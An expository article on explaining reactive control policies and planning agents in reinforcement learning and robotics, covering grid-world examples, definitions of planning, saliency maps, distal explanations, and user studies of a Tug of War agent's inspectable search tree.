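# Explaining reactive control policies and planning agents

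## Policies, plans and the agents that use them

A reactive control policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps an agent's current observation to an action. A planning agent considers sequences of future actions, predicts where they would lead and picks one. The difference matters to people who work beside a machine or are responsible for it, because they may need to know what it will do next and why. A planning agent can show them the sequence it chose, while a reactive agent, at least on the surface, has only its next action to show.

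In a toy example, a small robot starts in the bottom-left cell of a five-by-five grid and has to reach the top-right cell. It moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it drives into the outer wall. Its designer can give it either a list of eight moves (right four times, then up four times) or a table with one move for each cell ("right" everywhere in the first four columns, "up" in the last). If every move works as intended, the robot takes the same route either way, and an observer could not tell whether it was using the list or the table.

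Then a wheel slips on the third move, and the robot stays in the same cell for a turn. The robot with the list makes its remaining moves, one right and four up, and stops in the top row one cell short of the goal. The robot with the table reaches the goal one move late, because "right" was still the correct entry for the cell it was stuck in.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is the cell the robot occupies. The *observation* is the information the robot gets from its sensors. On a real robot this is usually less than the full state, but in the grid the two are the same. Each move is an *action*, and after each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that represents what the designer wants. Here the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. A *trajectory* is the robot's sequence of cells and moves, and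 a *rollout* is a trajectory produced by running a policy, either on the real robot or in a simulator.

The table is a *policy*, which strictly means any rule for choosing actions, even one that searches for an hour before acting. A *reactive* policy is one that goes from observation to action without computing an explicit sequence of later actions. The list is a *plan*, a sequence of possible future actions that an agent holds before carrying it out.

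A table of moves says nothing about how good each move is. For that there is the *Q-value*, the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^{2}R_{t+3}+\cdots \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s is the current state, a is the action, and each R is the reward at a later step. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces rewards more the later they arrive, and E denotes an average over any randomness. If γ is 0.9, moving right from the start has a Q-value of 0.9⁷, about 0.48, because the only reward arrives on the eighth move. Moving left into the wall wastes a turn, so its Q-value is 0.9⁸, about 0.43.

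A robot that stores these Q-values for every cell and move can act optimally without ever computing a route, by picking the move with the largest value in its current cell. Someone who knows γ can work out from the 0.48 that the goal is eight moves away, but not which eight moves lead there, because moving up from the start has the same Q-value as moving right.

To compute a route, the robot needs a *world model*, a component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. This lets the robot try moves without making them. Prediction is trivial in the grid (from the third cell of the bottom row, "up" leads to the third cell of the row above). There are 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves, and 70 of them end at the goal. A robot is planning if it runs sequences through its world model until it finds one of those 70 and then follows it. The robot with the ready-made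 list has a plan but isn't planning, because its designer did that beforehand.

### Between the table and the search

Many working agents fall somewhere between a lookup table and a full search. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) describes a reactive policy, which sits at one end of this range, as one that gets its action from a single forward pass of a neural network. After each action, the agent observes its surroundings again before choosing the next.

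Many robot policies now take in observations less often than they act. They output an *action chunk*, a short block of consecutive actions, as if each entry in the grid table held two or three moves. The robots in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) run chunks of 48 steps at 30 steps a second, so one chunk lasts 1.6 seconds. A chunk runs open-loop, which means without checking the sensors along the way. The list of eight moves failed for the same reason, and it is in effect a single chunk that covers the whole task. Park and Tulsiani (2026), in *πR²*, object that the policy cannot respond to anything that happens during a chunk. Their own version still predicts several actions at once but takes in a new observation every 40 milliseconds.

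How much an agent remembers is separate from how far ahead it commits itself. If a crate blocks the middle row of the grid's last column, the robot with the table drives up to it and keeps trying to move up until the battery dies. Remembering only that "up" had just failed there would be enough for a rule that sidesteps the crate. In *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages*, Saribatur and Eiter (2016) describe an agent that searches a grid for a missing person by always heading for the farthest point it can see and reach. The agent calls a planner to get to each such point, but it keeps no memory. In one three-by-three layout, it drives to a corner, finds that the farthest reachable point is now the corner it came from, and shuttles between the two forever.

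An agent at the far end of the range searches before every move. MuZero, a game-playing program, uses Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, concentrating on the branches that have turned out well so far, then makes one move and starts again. A grid robot built this way recovers from the slipped wheel as easily as the table does, and it drives around the crate once its sensors have put the crate into its world model. It also discards most of what it computes, and the plan it forms in one cell need not be the plan it follows from the next. A person who reads the first plan therefore learns what the agent would do if nothing changed.

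### What counts as planning

The designer might have made the grid table by running thousands of simulated crossings overnight and improving the entries a little after each one. This is a form of planning, which textbooks call background planning. The robot that later drives across the floor only looks up its moves. It doesn't weigh alternatives as it drives, because that happened earlier, outside the robot, and for every cell at once. In decision-time planning, the agent itself plans from its current state when it has to act. In discussions of how an agent chooses its moves, "planning" usually means decision-time planning unless the writer adds "background".

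Behaviour can look planned without being planned. Nothing in the table robot represents a corner, but a bystander who watches it run along the bottom row and up the last column will say that it is heading for the corner. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built a series of mobile robots on this principle in the 1980s. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) explains that they consisted of separate activities running in parallel, each connected directly to the world through perception and action, and that they worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Brooks called such a machine "a collection of competing behaviors" and held that any central control was something the observer read into it.

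Tests of an agent's behaviour can rule out planning, but confirming it is much harder, because a good enough set of learned habits can produce the same moves. If the goal moves to the middle of the grid, the table robot still drives to the corner, while the searching robot changes course. But a reactive network that receives the goal's position as part of its observation would also change course if its training had covered enough goals.

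So a definition has to refer to what goes on inside the agent. The one in Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, has three parts. An agent plans if it

- forms plans, meaning sequences of potential future actions;
- evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences;
- is influenced by the plans when it acts.

The grid robots show why each condition is needed. The table robot fails the first condition because it forms no sequence of actions. The robot that stores Q-values fails it too, though less clearly. A Q-value does predict consequences, but only for one action, and the robot never strings actions together. The robot with the list has a sequence and follows it but never evaluates it. The last condition excludes a machine that works out a good route and then moves for unrelated reasons. This is a real concern with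 neural networks, where researchers can often find information that the network carries but doesn't use. An action chunk is a borderline case. It is a sequence and the robot acts on it, but the output doesn't show whether the network compared it with anything before producing it.

The definition does not require an explicit world model, unlike the usual one in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. In that field, decision-time planning usually means consulting a world model to find the actions with the best long-run results. MuZero, which learned its world model, fits the usual definition, and so does AlphaZero, an earlier program whose designers supplied the rules of the game. A *model-free agent* learns by trial and error and has no separate world model built into it, so the usual definition excludes it regardless of what it computes internally. Bush and colleagues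 wanted to know whether such an agent, a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, could have learned to plan anyway, so they require only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions somehow.

A model-free network can count as planning under existing definitions. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, and neuroscientists define it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Neither definition requires a particular mechanism for predicting outcomes. However, defining planning this broadly makes it harder to identify. An engineer can point to the world model and the search in MuZero, but a model-free network has no such parts, so anyone who claims that it plans needs to provide evidence about its internal activity.

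### Where the distinction comes from

Until about 1985, according to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), most robotics researchers assumed that a mobile robot should work in sequence: sensors build a world model, a planner turns the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system carries out the plan much as a computer runs a program. This approach was called sense-plan-act. It placed all the intelligence in the planner and treated execution as routine.

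It failed in two ways already seen in the grid. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and if one step had an unexpected outcome, the robot carried out the remaining steps in the wrong place. Gat reports that the second problem was known in the laboratory as "running researcher syndrome", because a researcher had to chase the robot and hit the emergency stop.

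Several groups responded in the mid-1980s with robots that chose their actions from the current situation. Sense-plan-act was so dominant that the new work was called "reactive planning", a term Gat calls self-contradictory. The term still causes confusion because much of the work it describes computes only the next action, not a sequence. Brooks went furthest, with a subsumption architecture that used no plans and stored as little information as possible, on the view that the world is its own best model. It stacked layers of very simple machines, each wired from sensors towards motors, and let the higher layers override signals in the lower ones. These robots were fast enough to be driving round the laboratory while rival robots were still computing.

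These robots also had limits. The most ambitious of them, Herbert, collected soda cans from offices, and Gat could find no record of it ever completing the job without a mistake. One problem was the sensors. A smooth wall can reflect an ultrasonic pulse away from the robot, so the robot doesn't detect the wall and, if it has no memory, drives into it. Another researcher who tried subsumption complained that similar states of the world could require different actions depending on context. The grid table also has a precursor from this period, the "universal plan", which specified in advance the right response to every possible state. Its weaknesses were that a robot often cannot tell which state it is in, and that the response doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier.

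Around 1990, at least three groups arrived at much the same compromise, with a fast reactive controller at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and a sequencer between them that switches the controller from one behaviour to another. Gat, who designed one of these systems and so is not a neutral source, classifies the layers by what they store. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores memories of the past, and the planner stores predictions about the future.

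### The case for each

Speed is still the simplest argument for reacting. A robot that handles objects has to respond to changes within tens of milliseconds. In its simplest form, DreamZero, the 14-billion-parameter robot model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, needed about 5.7 seconds on a single graphics processor to produce one chunk of actions. Its developers had to let the robot carry out one chunk while the network computed the next, and to aim for a delay below about 200 milliseconds. DreamZero is not a tree search, but these figures give an idea of how much delay a large predictive model can add when a robot needs to respond quickly.

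In Labiosa and Hanna's set-up, each move takes one unit of time, and planning k moves ahead takes a further αk units, where α is the time needed per step of search. If α is one half, the grid robot spends four units planning its eight moves and eight units making them, twelve in all. The table robot takes eight units, or nine if a wheel slips. Planning saves time only when the table's mistakes would waste more than four moves.

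With the crate in the way, they waste all of them. Reactive policies are therefore "robust to surprise" only in a limited sense. They cope very well with being knocked into a situation that their training covered, because they start afresh from whatever they observe. Outside that range they can fail badly, and this is where the case for planning is strongest. World models also learn from data and so have similar limits, but Labiosa and Hanna cite earlier work in which world models performed better than reactive policies in unfamiliar states.

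A planner can also use extra time to improve its decisions. *VPFlow* (2026) calls the leading reactive methods for reaching goals "robust and efficient" but static, because further computation after training doesn't improve their decisions. *MA-WAM* (2026) tests how much planning helps by comparing three ways of using the same frozen policy: acting on its single proposal, picking at random from eight proposals, and choosing among eight with a world model that ranks them by simulating eight steps ahead. Planning helped little when the reactive policy was already good or the world model ranked the candidates unreliably.

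An agent can switch between reacting and planning. Labiosa and Hanna trained several copies of a reactive network, treated disagreement among them as a sign that a situation was unfamiliar, and trained a second policy to decide from that signal when to call the planner. The combined agent reached its goals sooner than one that always reacted or one that always planned. They then trained the reactive network further on the planner's rollouts. As the network improved, the agent called the planner less often and moved towards purely reactive control. An agent like this therefore has a plan that could help explain its actions less often as it gets better at its task.

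## Why people find reactive policies harder to follow

We can always explain a reactive agent's action by citing what its sensors registered and how its policy maps that input to an action. People usually want a different sort of explanation. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, hold that when people think behaviour was intentional, they mostly explain it with *reasons*, the beliefs and desires that led the person to decide on it. When they think it was unintentional, they give *causes*. For example, Anne's wish to do well in a test is a reason if it leads her to choose to study all night, but only a cause if it makes her nervous.

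A reason connects an action with an expected result. A person wants an outcome, believes that an action will lead to it, and so decides to act. The grid robot that searches has a counterpart to each of these steps, whether or not it wants or believes anything. Its goal is the top-right cell, its world model predicts that a route starting with "right" leads there, and so it moves right. The table robot has no counterpart to the belief. Its reward identifies the goal, but nothing in the robot connects the present move with reaching it.

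According to Malle and colleagues, a reason stops making sense if the person was unaware of it. It would be odd to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room, but that she didn't know he had helped. "The robot went right because the goal is in the far corner" is odd in the same way if nothing in the robot represents the corner. An explanation can then give only the background, which is that someone trained the robot and the training produced the entry "right". People do explain each other by background, as when they say Kim didn't vote because her family is apolitical, but they don't learn from this what Kim was weighing up.

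Observers have trouble giving reasons even for other people's actions. In the first of the paper's six studies, 139 students recalled behaviour they had tried to explain. They gave an average of 1.31 reasons and 0.62 pieces of background for their own intentional acts, and 0.70 reasons and 1.14 pieces of background for other people's. Background was unusually common in this study, and in most of the later ones observers gave more reasons than background. Beliefs are especially hard to guess from outside because they include details such as the options a person rejected and the long-term consequences they considered. A planner's search contains these kinds of details.

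People explain machines by their aims too. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people animated clips of a car in traffic and asked them to explain what it did. Half of them read that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car. Another 382 people then rated the explanations. The more an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions, the better people rated it, and no other feature predicted the ratings as well. It made no difference whether the writer had read that the car was self-driving. Even when the researchers asked only for a description of the car's actions, 138 of 361 answers referred to a purpose, although this count relied on keywords as loose as "have to".

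These results are weaker evidence than they look. Answers to a question about what had influenced the car scored as well as answers to a question about its goal. The raters, unlike the writers, did not know where the car was going, so an explanation that named the destination gave them new information. Nobody had to predict what the car would do next, so the study shows which explanations people like, but not which ones help them.

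### The size of a policy

A policy has to cover every possible course of events, while a plan covers only one. Suppose the grid has ten doors, each open or shut, and the robot can see all ten. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of doors, and the robot may be in any of 25 cells, so the policy's table needs 25,600 entries. The searching robot checks which doors are open and produces one route, which is eight moves long if a shortest route is clear. With ten more doors, the table would need over 26 million entries, but the route would still never need more than 24 moves, because there is no point in entering any cell twice.

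Reading all 25,600 entries is impractical, so some researchers show people selected moments of an agent's behaviour instead. But the comparison makes the planner seem easier to understand than it is. Its route shows only what the robot will do today, and a safety inspector who wants to know whether the robot ever enters the storeroom would need a route for every combination of open and closed doors. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of events or a single action. A plan already describes one sequence, but an inspector who needs to understand the whole policy may be no better off with a planner.

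There is also less to learn than the number of entries suggests. The rule "right in the first four columns, up in the last" replaces all 25 entries of the original table. That rule doesn't work with the doors, but a policy that handles them might still follow some pattern that fits on a page. If a trained neural network follows such a pattern, it doesn't display it, so a person has to find it.

### Policy and environment together

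A reader who had memorised every entry would still know only half of what determines the robot's path. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, keep the two halves apart. The policy gives the probability of each action in a state, P(a|s), and the environment gives the probability of each next state after that action, P(s′|a,s). The probability of a whole trajectory from a starting state s₀ multiplies the two together at every step:

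$$P(a_0,s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_T \mid s_0)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid a_t,s_t)$$

The table supplies only the first factor. If the wheels slip on one move in ten, the robot has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of reaching the goal in eight turns. With the same table, the chance falls to 0.4% on a polished floor where the wheels slip half the time.

This limits a policy's *temporal interpretability*, or how well a person can tell from it what the agent will do over the next several steps. Each action helps determine the next observation, so a reader who misjudges where the robot will be after three moves will probably look up the wrong entry for the fourth.

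A planner's route depends on the environment just as much, but the planner has already combined its choices with its predictions, and a person can inspect the result. Someone who knows that the floor is wet can see that the route assumes a dry one and object before the robot sets off. With a reactive policy, the person has to use their own model of the world to predict where the robot will go.

How hard a reactive policy is to follow depends on the environment. Anyone can trace the original grid table with a finger, and an engineer with a good simulator can run even a huge policy forward and watch. A rollout shows what the agent will do in that simulation, but not why. Q-values don't explain why either, since they have been proven not to reveal, in general, which future an agent expects.

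### What a saliency map leaves out

A common way to examine a reactive network is to make a *saliency map*, a picture of which parts of the input influenced an action. One method blurs a small patch of the image, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. It repeats this across the image and colours each patch by the size of the change. Other methods mask whole objects or directly calculate the network's sensitivity to each pixel. Researchers first developed these methods for networks that classify images.

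If the grid robot worked from a camera image, a saliency map for its first move might highlight the robot and the door to its right. This would suggest that the robot reacts to the door, but it would not show that the door leads to the last column and from there to the goal. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that such methods can identify the features behind one action but don't show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. Classifiers hardly have this problem, because labelling one photograph does not determine which photograph comes next.

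People tend to fill in the missing purpose themselves, and they can get it wrong. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a well-known strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball destroys the bricks at the top. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) shows a saliency map in which the tunnel lights up brightly, from which a viewer might infer that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested this by reflecting the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side. The bright patch did not follow the tunnel, even when they reflected the ball and paddle as well, so the network was not responding to tunnels in general.

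Few researchers had made such checks. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims went beyond saying what the agent was "focusing" on and offered an explanation, and only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but poor at confirming them. Six years later, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of saliency maps with such agents as mainly exploratory. It also cites more systematic work, including a study which found that as agents got better at Atari games, the parts of the screen that influenced them became more like the parts human players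 look at.

### Actions that enable other actions

In planning, a *causal link* records that one action brings about a condition that a later action needs. For example, a robot picks up a key because it needs the key to unlock a door later. Baier and colleagues describe causal links as a widely used way to justify an action by its contribution to the whole plan. A reactive policy's actions can't be justified this way because the policy has no later steps to link them to.

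*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Madumal et al., 2020) tries to explain what an agent's action will lead to, even when the agent itself does not plan ahead. The researchers first had thirty participants watch agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. In each of eight rounds, participants predicted an agent's next action and then explained its behaviour in their own words. The researchers sorted the 240 explanations by the ideas in them. References to the agent's actions and to features of the game were the most common, and references to what the agent would do later came third. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers to attack. The prediction task may have encouraged people to talk about the future.

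Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain: A enables B, and B causes C. A storm leaves water on the road, the water makes ice possible, and the ice causes an accident. Madumal and colleagues call B the "distal" action when it lies in the agent's future. Their system finds it with three components:

- a small decision tree that imitates the policy and identifies the conditions behind the current action;
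- a hand-drawn graph of how actions affect the game and lead to rewards;
- a second neural network, trained on records of the agent's play, that predicts which later action the current one enables.

The system might explain that the agent is training a marine because it has fewer than 18 units, so that it can attack and destroy more enemy units and buildings. The system can also give a *contrastive explanation*, which explains why the agent did one thing instead of another.

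The researchers then tested these explanations on 90 people. Each participant saw three scenarios: one with no explanation, one with a causal explanation that gave the action's effects and the goal, and one with a distal explanation. In the battle and rescue scenarios, participants watched four new clips and chose what the agent would do next. In the collaborative scenario, where the person and the agent built things together, they chose what they themselves should do next. The table shows the share of correct answers.

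| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations did better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but their gain over causal explanations was statistically significant only in the collaborative scenario. Participants' opinions followed a similar pattern. In the collaborative scenario, they gave distal explanations more top ratings for being complete, sufficient, satisfying and helpful to understanding. In the battle scenario, distal explanations did significantly better only on sufficiency, and in the rescue scenario they did not do significantly better on any of the four. Madumal and colleagues leave the reason open. Perhaps a partner who has to prepare for the agent's later action needs to know what it is, while someone predicting only the next move does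 not.

The study supports the idea that people benefit from hearing what an action is leading up to. It doesn't show that planning agents are easier to follow, because it didn't include any. The agents it used had no plan. A separate network that had learned what usually follows supplied the later action mentioned in the explanation, so the explanation could be helpful without being *faithful*, that is, without describing what actually produced the behaviour.

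### When a rule is easier to read than a plan

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees is a reactive policy, and its owner understands it completely. A plan for the same heating system would list the switching times for the whole winter. Baier and colleagues concede that a plan with hundreds or thousands of steps is hard to communicate, even in classical planning, where a plan is only a sequence of actions. Planners can also change their plans partway through, and then someone has to explain the change.

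A policy can be more complex than a thermostat's and still have a short description. The decision trees of Madumal and colleagues had no more end points than the agent had actions. The tree for the StarCraft agent had only three questions about two quantities, the number of units and the number of barracks, yet it predicted the agent's next action 97% of the time. This suggests that much of the trouble people have with reactive policies comes from neural networks and has little to do with reacting. Saulières lists 54 papers on policies with a more readable structure, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or a hierarchy of sub-tasks.

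The same experiment shows a limit of this argument. For an agent that controlled a two-legged walker, the small tree was right 68% of the time, and letting the tree grow without limit raised this only to 69%. These scores are also for single steps, with the true state supplied each time. If the errors were independent, a tree that is right 97% of the time would get ten actions in a row right about three times in four, and the walker's tree would do so about once in fifty.

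Planning agents can be hard to follow too. AlphaGo, a program that searched ahead before each move, surprised commentators and its opponent Lee Sedol with its 37th move in the second game of their 2016 match. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, recount that David Silver, one of the researchers behind AlphaGo, reportedly had no idea why it had made the move until he examined its calculations. The search didn't make the move understandable to people watching, but it left a record that an expert could consult afterwards.

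People can also be too quick to think they understand a reactive agent. In a 1944 experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers of a film of moving geometric shapes described the shapes as characters with motives. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that people who interpret an opaque agent in this way risk deceiving themselves. Attributing intentions is useful because goals usually stay the same when circumstances change. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of someone who intends to drive home and will take another road if the usual one is closed. The table robot cannot adapt like this, so an onlooker who has watched it reach the corner a hundred times will wrongly expect it to go round a crate. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that people will go on attributing intentions to machines, so they treat each supposed intention as a hypothesis and use records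 of the agent's behaviour to measure how well it holds.

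## A strategy-game agent that shows its search tree

Tug of War is a two-player strategy game that researchers at Oregon State University built on the StarCraft II engine. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base at their end of each one. Before every 30-second wave, both players choose a lane and buy buildings there. Each building sends out one unit per wave, and the units march and fight by themselves. Each of the three unit types (marines, immortals and banelings) beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

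In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that plays this game by searching ahead. They also built an interface for inspecting its search. The interface shows the futures the agent compared when it chose its action, so the explanation is faithful. This makes the agent a useful standard for judging explanations of agents that have no plan to show.

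### How the agent chooses

Before each wave, the agent receives a summary of the game that a human player could also read. It lists the wave number, the health of the bases, the agent's unspent money, both sides' buildings, and how many units of each type are in each quarter of each lane. It leaves out exact positions and the health of individual units, so Lam and colleagues call it an *abstract state*. The search uses three learned components:

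- a transition model, which predicts the abstract state 30 seconds later from the current one and both players' purchases;
- an action ranker, which scores the possible purchases so that the search can ignore all but the most promising;
- a value function, which estimates the probability of winning from a given state.

The ranker is necessary because a player can sometimes choose among tens of thousands of purchases. From the current state, the search keeps 20 purchases for the agent and 10 for its opponent, which makes 200 pairs. The transition model predicts a state for each pair. From each of these states, the search keeps five purchases for the agent and three for the opponent, which makes 15 pairs. The tree ends in 200 × 15 = 3,000 *leaves*, each two waves, or one minute, ahead of the current state.

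The value function scores every leaf, and a rule called *minimax* carries the scores back to the present. Minimax assumes that the opponent will answer each purchase in the way that is worst for the agent, and it picks the purchase whose worst case is best:

$$f^{*}=\arg\max_{f}\,\min_{e}\,\max_{f'}\,\min_{e'}\;v\big(T(T(s,f,e),f',e')\big)$$

Here s is the current state, T is the transition model and v is the value function. The agent buys f in the first wave and f′ in the second, and the enemy buys e in the first and e′ in the second.

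The tree's 3,000 leaves are too many to read, so the screen first shows only the line of play that minimax rates best for both sides. The viewer can then open other branches one at a time. At the 20th decision of one game, the agent's top-ranked move was to add one marine building and one immortal building in the top lane, and it predicted that its opponent would add five marine buildings there. It estimated an 88.8% chance of winning by destroying the enemy's top base. Its fourth choice scored 84.0%. A viewer who wonders why the agent didn't make that purchase can open both branches and compare the predicted armies, which provides a contrastive explanation without any extra components.

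### Looking for mistakes in the tree

Lam and colleagues wanted to know whether people could use the tree to find errors. They reasoned that minimax is sound, so bad play must come from something the agent has learned badly. A person can check one prediction against the rules of the game without following the whole search.

The people who tried this were three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's designers. They worked together for about four hours, and they chose from 13 games that the agent had lost, since a lost game seemed likelier to contain a mistake. Early decisions told them little because almost every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. They got further by looking just before that estimate dropped suddenly, or where it varied widely from one purchase to the next. They found several kinds of flaw:

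- Damage to a base is permanent, but the transition model predicted that a nearly destroyed base would have more health one wave later.
- It predicted two immortals for an opponent that had no building to produce them.
- When both players bought only in the top lane, different purchases there changed the predicted number of marines in the bottom lane.
- The agent predicted that its own base would have almost no health left, which should have ended the game. The search added another wave anyway, and the value function gave this impossible state some chance of winning. Minimax carried that chance back up the tree, where it lifted a losing line above a better one.
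- Two almost identical lines of play led to almost identical states, but the value function expected to win in the top lane from one and in the bottom lane from the other.

Most of these flaws are easy to describe in general terms, so a program can look for more of them. The team wrote a script that searched six lost games for predictions that a base would regain health. It found this error shortly before the agent's defeat in four of the games, and some of the predicted gains were above 10%.

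The five insiders found real flaws, which anyone who knows the rules can confirm, but they didn't show that other people would find them. The team knew how the components worked and where training had been thin, and they had designed the screen they were testing. They didn't spend another four hours with only the replays, for comparison, and they couldn't know how many flaws they had missed. They also didn't show that these flaws lost the games. They examined only defeats, and the trees from the agent's victories might contain just as many flaws.

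### The same tree in other hands

A year later, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) turned the script into a general tool in *Beyond Value*. The user writes a rule, such as "a base never gains health", and the tool finds every place in the trees that breaks it. The developers tried it on one lost game with 29 decisions. About a quarter of the transitions the agent had predicted (26,540 of 103,520) showed the enemy's top base gaining health. The agent still won 80% to 90% of its games against various model-free opponents, so errors in the tree evidently need not lead to bad play.

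Lam and colleagues then gave the tool to seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game. After a half-hour tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules. They wrote 126, of which 98 followed from the game's own rules, 12 described what should usually hold, and 16 were wrong.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022), the same laboratory ran a larger experiment with 65 people who had no training in AI but had played strategy games for at least ten hours. It showed them trees that contained ten known bugs. About half of the participants followed a structured review adapted from US Army debriefings, working through the tree a row at a time and writing down what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. The others explored the same trees as they liked. An earlier qualitative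 study, *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), had suggested that such a review helps people prove an agent's predictions wrong.

Participants found 23% of the ten bugs on average with the review and 8% without it. Only 18% of the problems reported with the review, and 12% of those reported without it, were among the ten bugs.

The task was also easier than a real inspection. Khanna and colleagues displayed five of the agent's 20 candidate purchases, chosen so that every bug was in view, and exaggerated bugs that were too subtle to notice easily. But two hours was probably too short. Everyone in the experiment had the tree, so it measures only the effect of adding the review. The results do suggest that a readable search tree is not enough on its own, since people who had the tree but no method missed about nine in ten bugs.

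### How classical planners justify a plan

The states in the Tug of War tree are readable, but the steps between them are harder to follow because the transition model is a neural network that outputs the next state without showing which purchase led to which change. A classical planner works from a written model that lists each action's *preconditions*, which must hold beforehand, and its *effects*. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) surveys the explanations that such a model makes possible.

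If someone asks why a robot is fetching a key, the planner can follow the causal links forward to the goal. The key lets the robot unlock a door, and the open door lets it drive through. A long plan contains many links, so one method that Chakraborti and colleagues describe keeps only the smallest set that justifies every action.

If the Tug of War agent had used a model like this, "has an immortal building" would have been a precondition for producing immortals, so the search could not have added immortals without one. But somebody has to supply the model. For example, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) describes a robot that uses a graph of the task to explain its progress on shared tasks, such as picking up a trolley. The robot's designers adjusted the details of the graph by hand.

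People often ask instead why the robot didn't do what they expected. If they expected it to start by going up, the planner can add "the first move is up" as a constraint, find the best plan that obeys it, and compare that plan with the robot's own. The alternative might take twelve moves, for example, while the robot's plan takes eight. The two plans may also be equally good, as they would be in the empty grid.

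This doesn't help when the person and the robot disagree about the facts. If a crate blocks the last column and the person doesn't know about it, the robot's detour looks pointless to them. *Model reconciliation* handles such cases by giving the planner a second model, an estimate of what the person believes about the task. The planner searches for the smallest set of corrections that would make the robot's plan the best one in the person's model. Here, the robot would only need to say "There is a crate in the last column." It need not mention a second crate that the person also doesn't know about if that crate doesn't affect the route.

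In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) compare this to a doctor who explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague. It is hard to know what the listener believes. The original method assumed that the planner already knew, while later versions consider several possible models or learn which corrections people find satisfying. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that the last approach may produce false explanations because it aims to satisfy people.

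These justifications depend on the planner's model of the task and would be the same whatever search method it used. Chakraborti and colleagues regard displays of the search as mainly useful for debugging and think that explanations based on the model suit ordinary users better. The Tug of War studies fit that view, since they tested the tree only for finding bugs.

### The network at the end of each branch

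The explanation for the purchase at the 20th decision ends with a neural network's output, 88.8%. The tree covers two waves of a game that can last 40, so the value function has to account for everything that happens afterwards. Lam and colleagues trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning, as the Q-function of an agent that played without search. The same network also ranks the actions. The planner therefore contains a reactive player that selects which purchases the search considers and estimates how good each leaf is, and the tree doesn't show the reasons for either judgement.

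The network divides its estimate according to how the game might end. Each of the four bases could be destroyed, or could be the weakest when time runs out, which makes eight outcomes whose probabilities add up to 100%. This breakdown let the team notice that the value function's prediction had shifted from one lane to the other between two almost identical states. In a similar bug that Khanna and colleagues showed to participants, the agent predicted near-certain defeat after one purchase and near-certain victory after a very similar one. People can see that two such estimates conflict, but they have little to check a single estimate against.

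### Search over states that people cannot read

MuZero also searches a tree, but each state is a *latent state*, a block of numbers with no assigned meaning, rather than a list of buildings and base health. One network turns the observation into a latent state. A second, the dynamics network, predicts the next latent state and the reward for each action, and a third estimates how good a state is and which moves look promising. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that the model only has to predict what matters for planning, not reconstruct what the agent observes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a model *value-equivalent* because it preserves the quantities needed for control and can lose other details. The rule-checking tool from 2022 cannot work on MuZero because a rule about base health needs a number that stands for base health.

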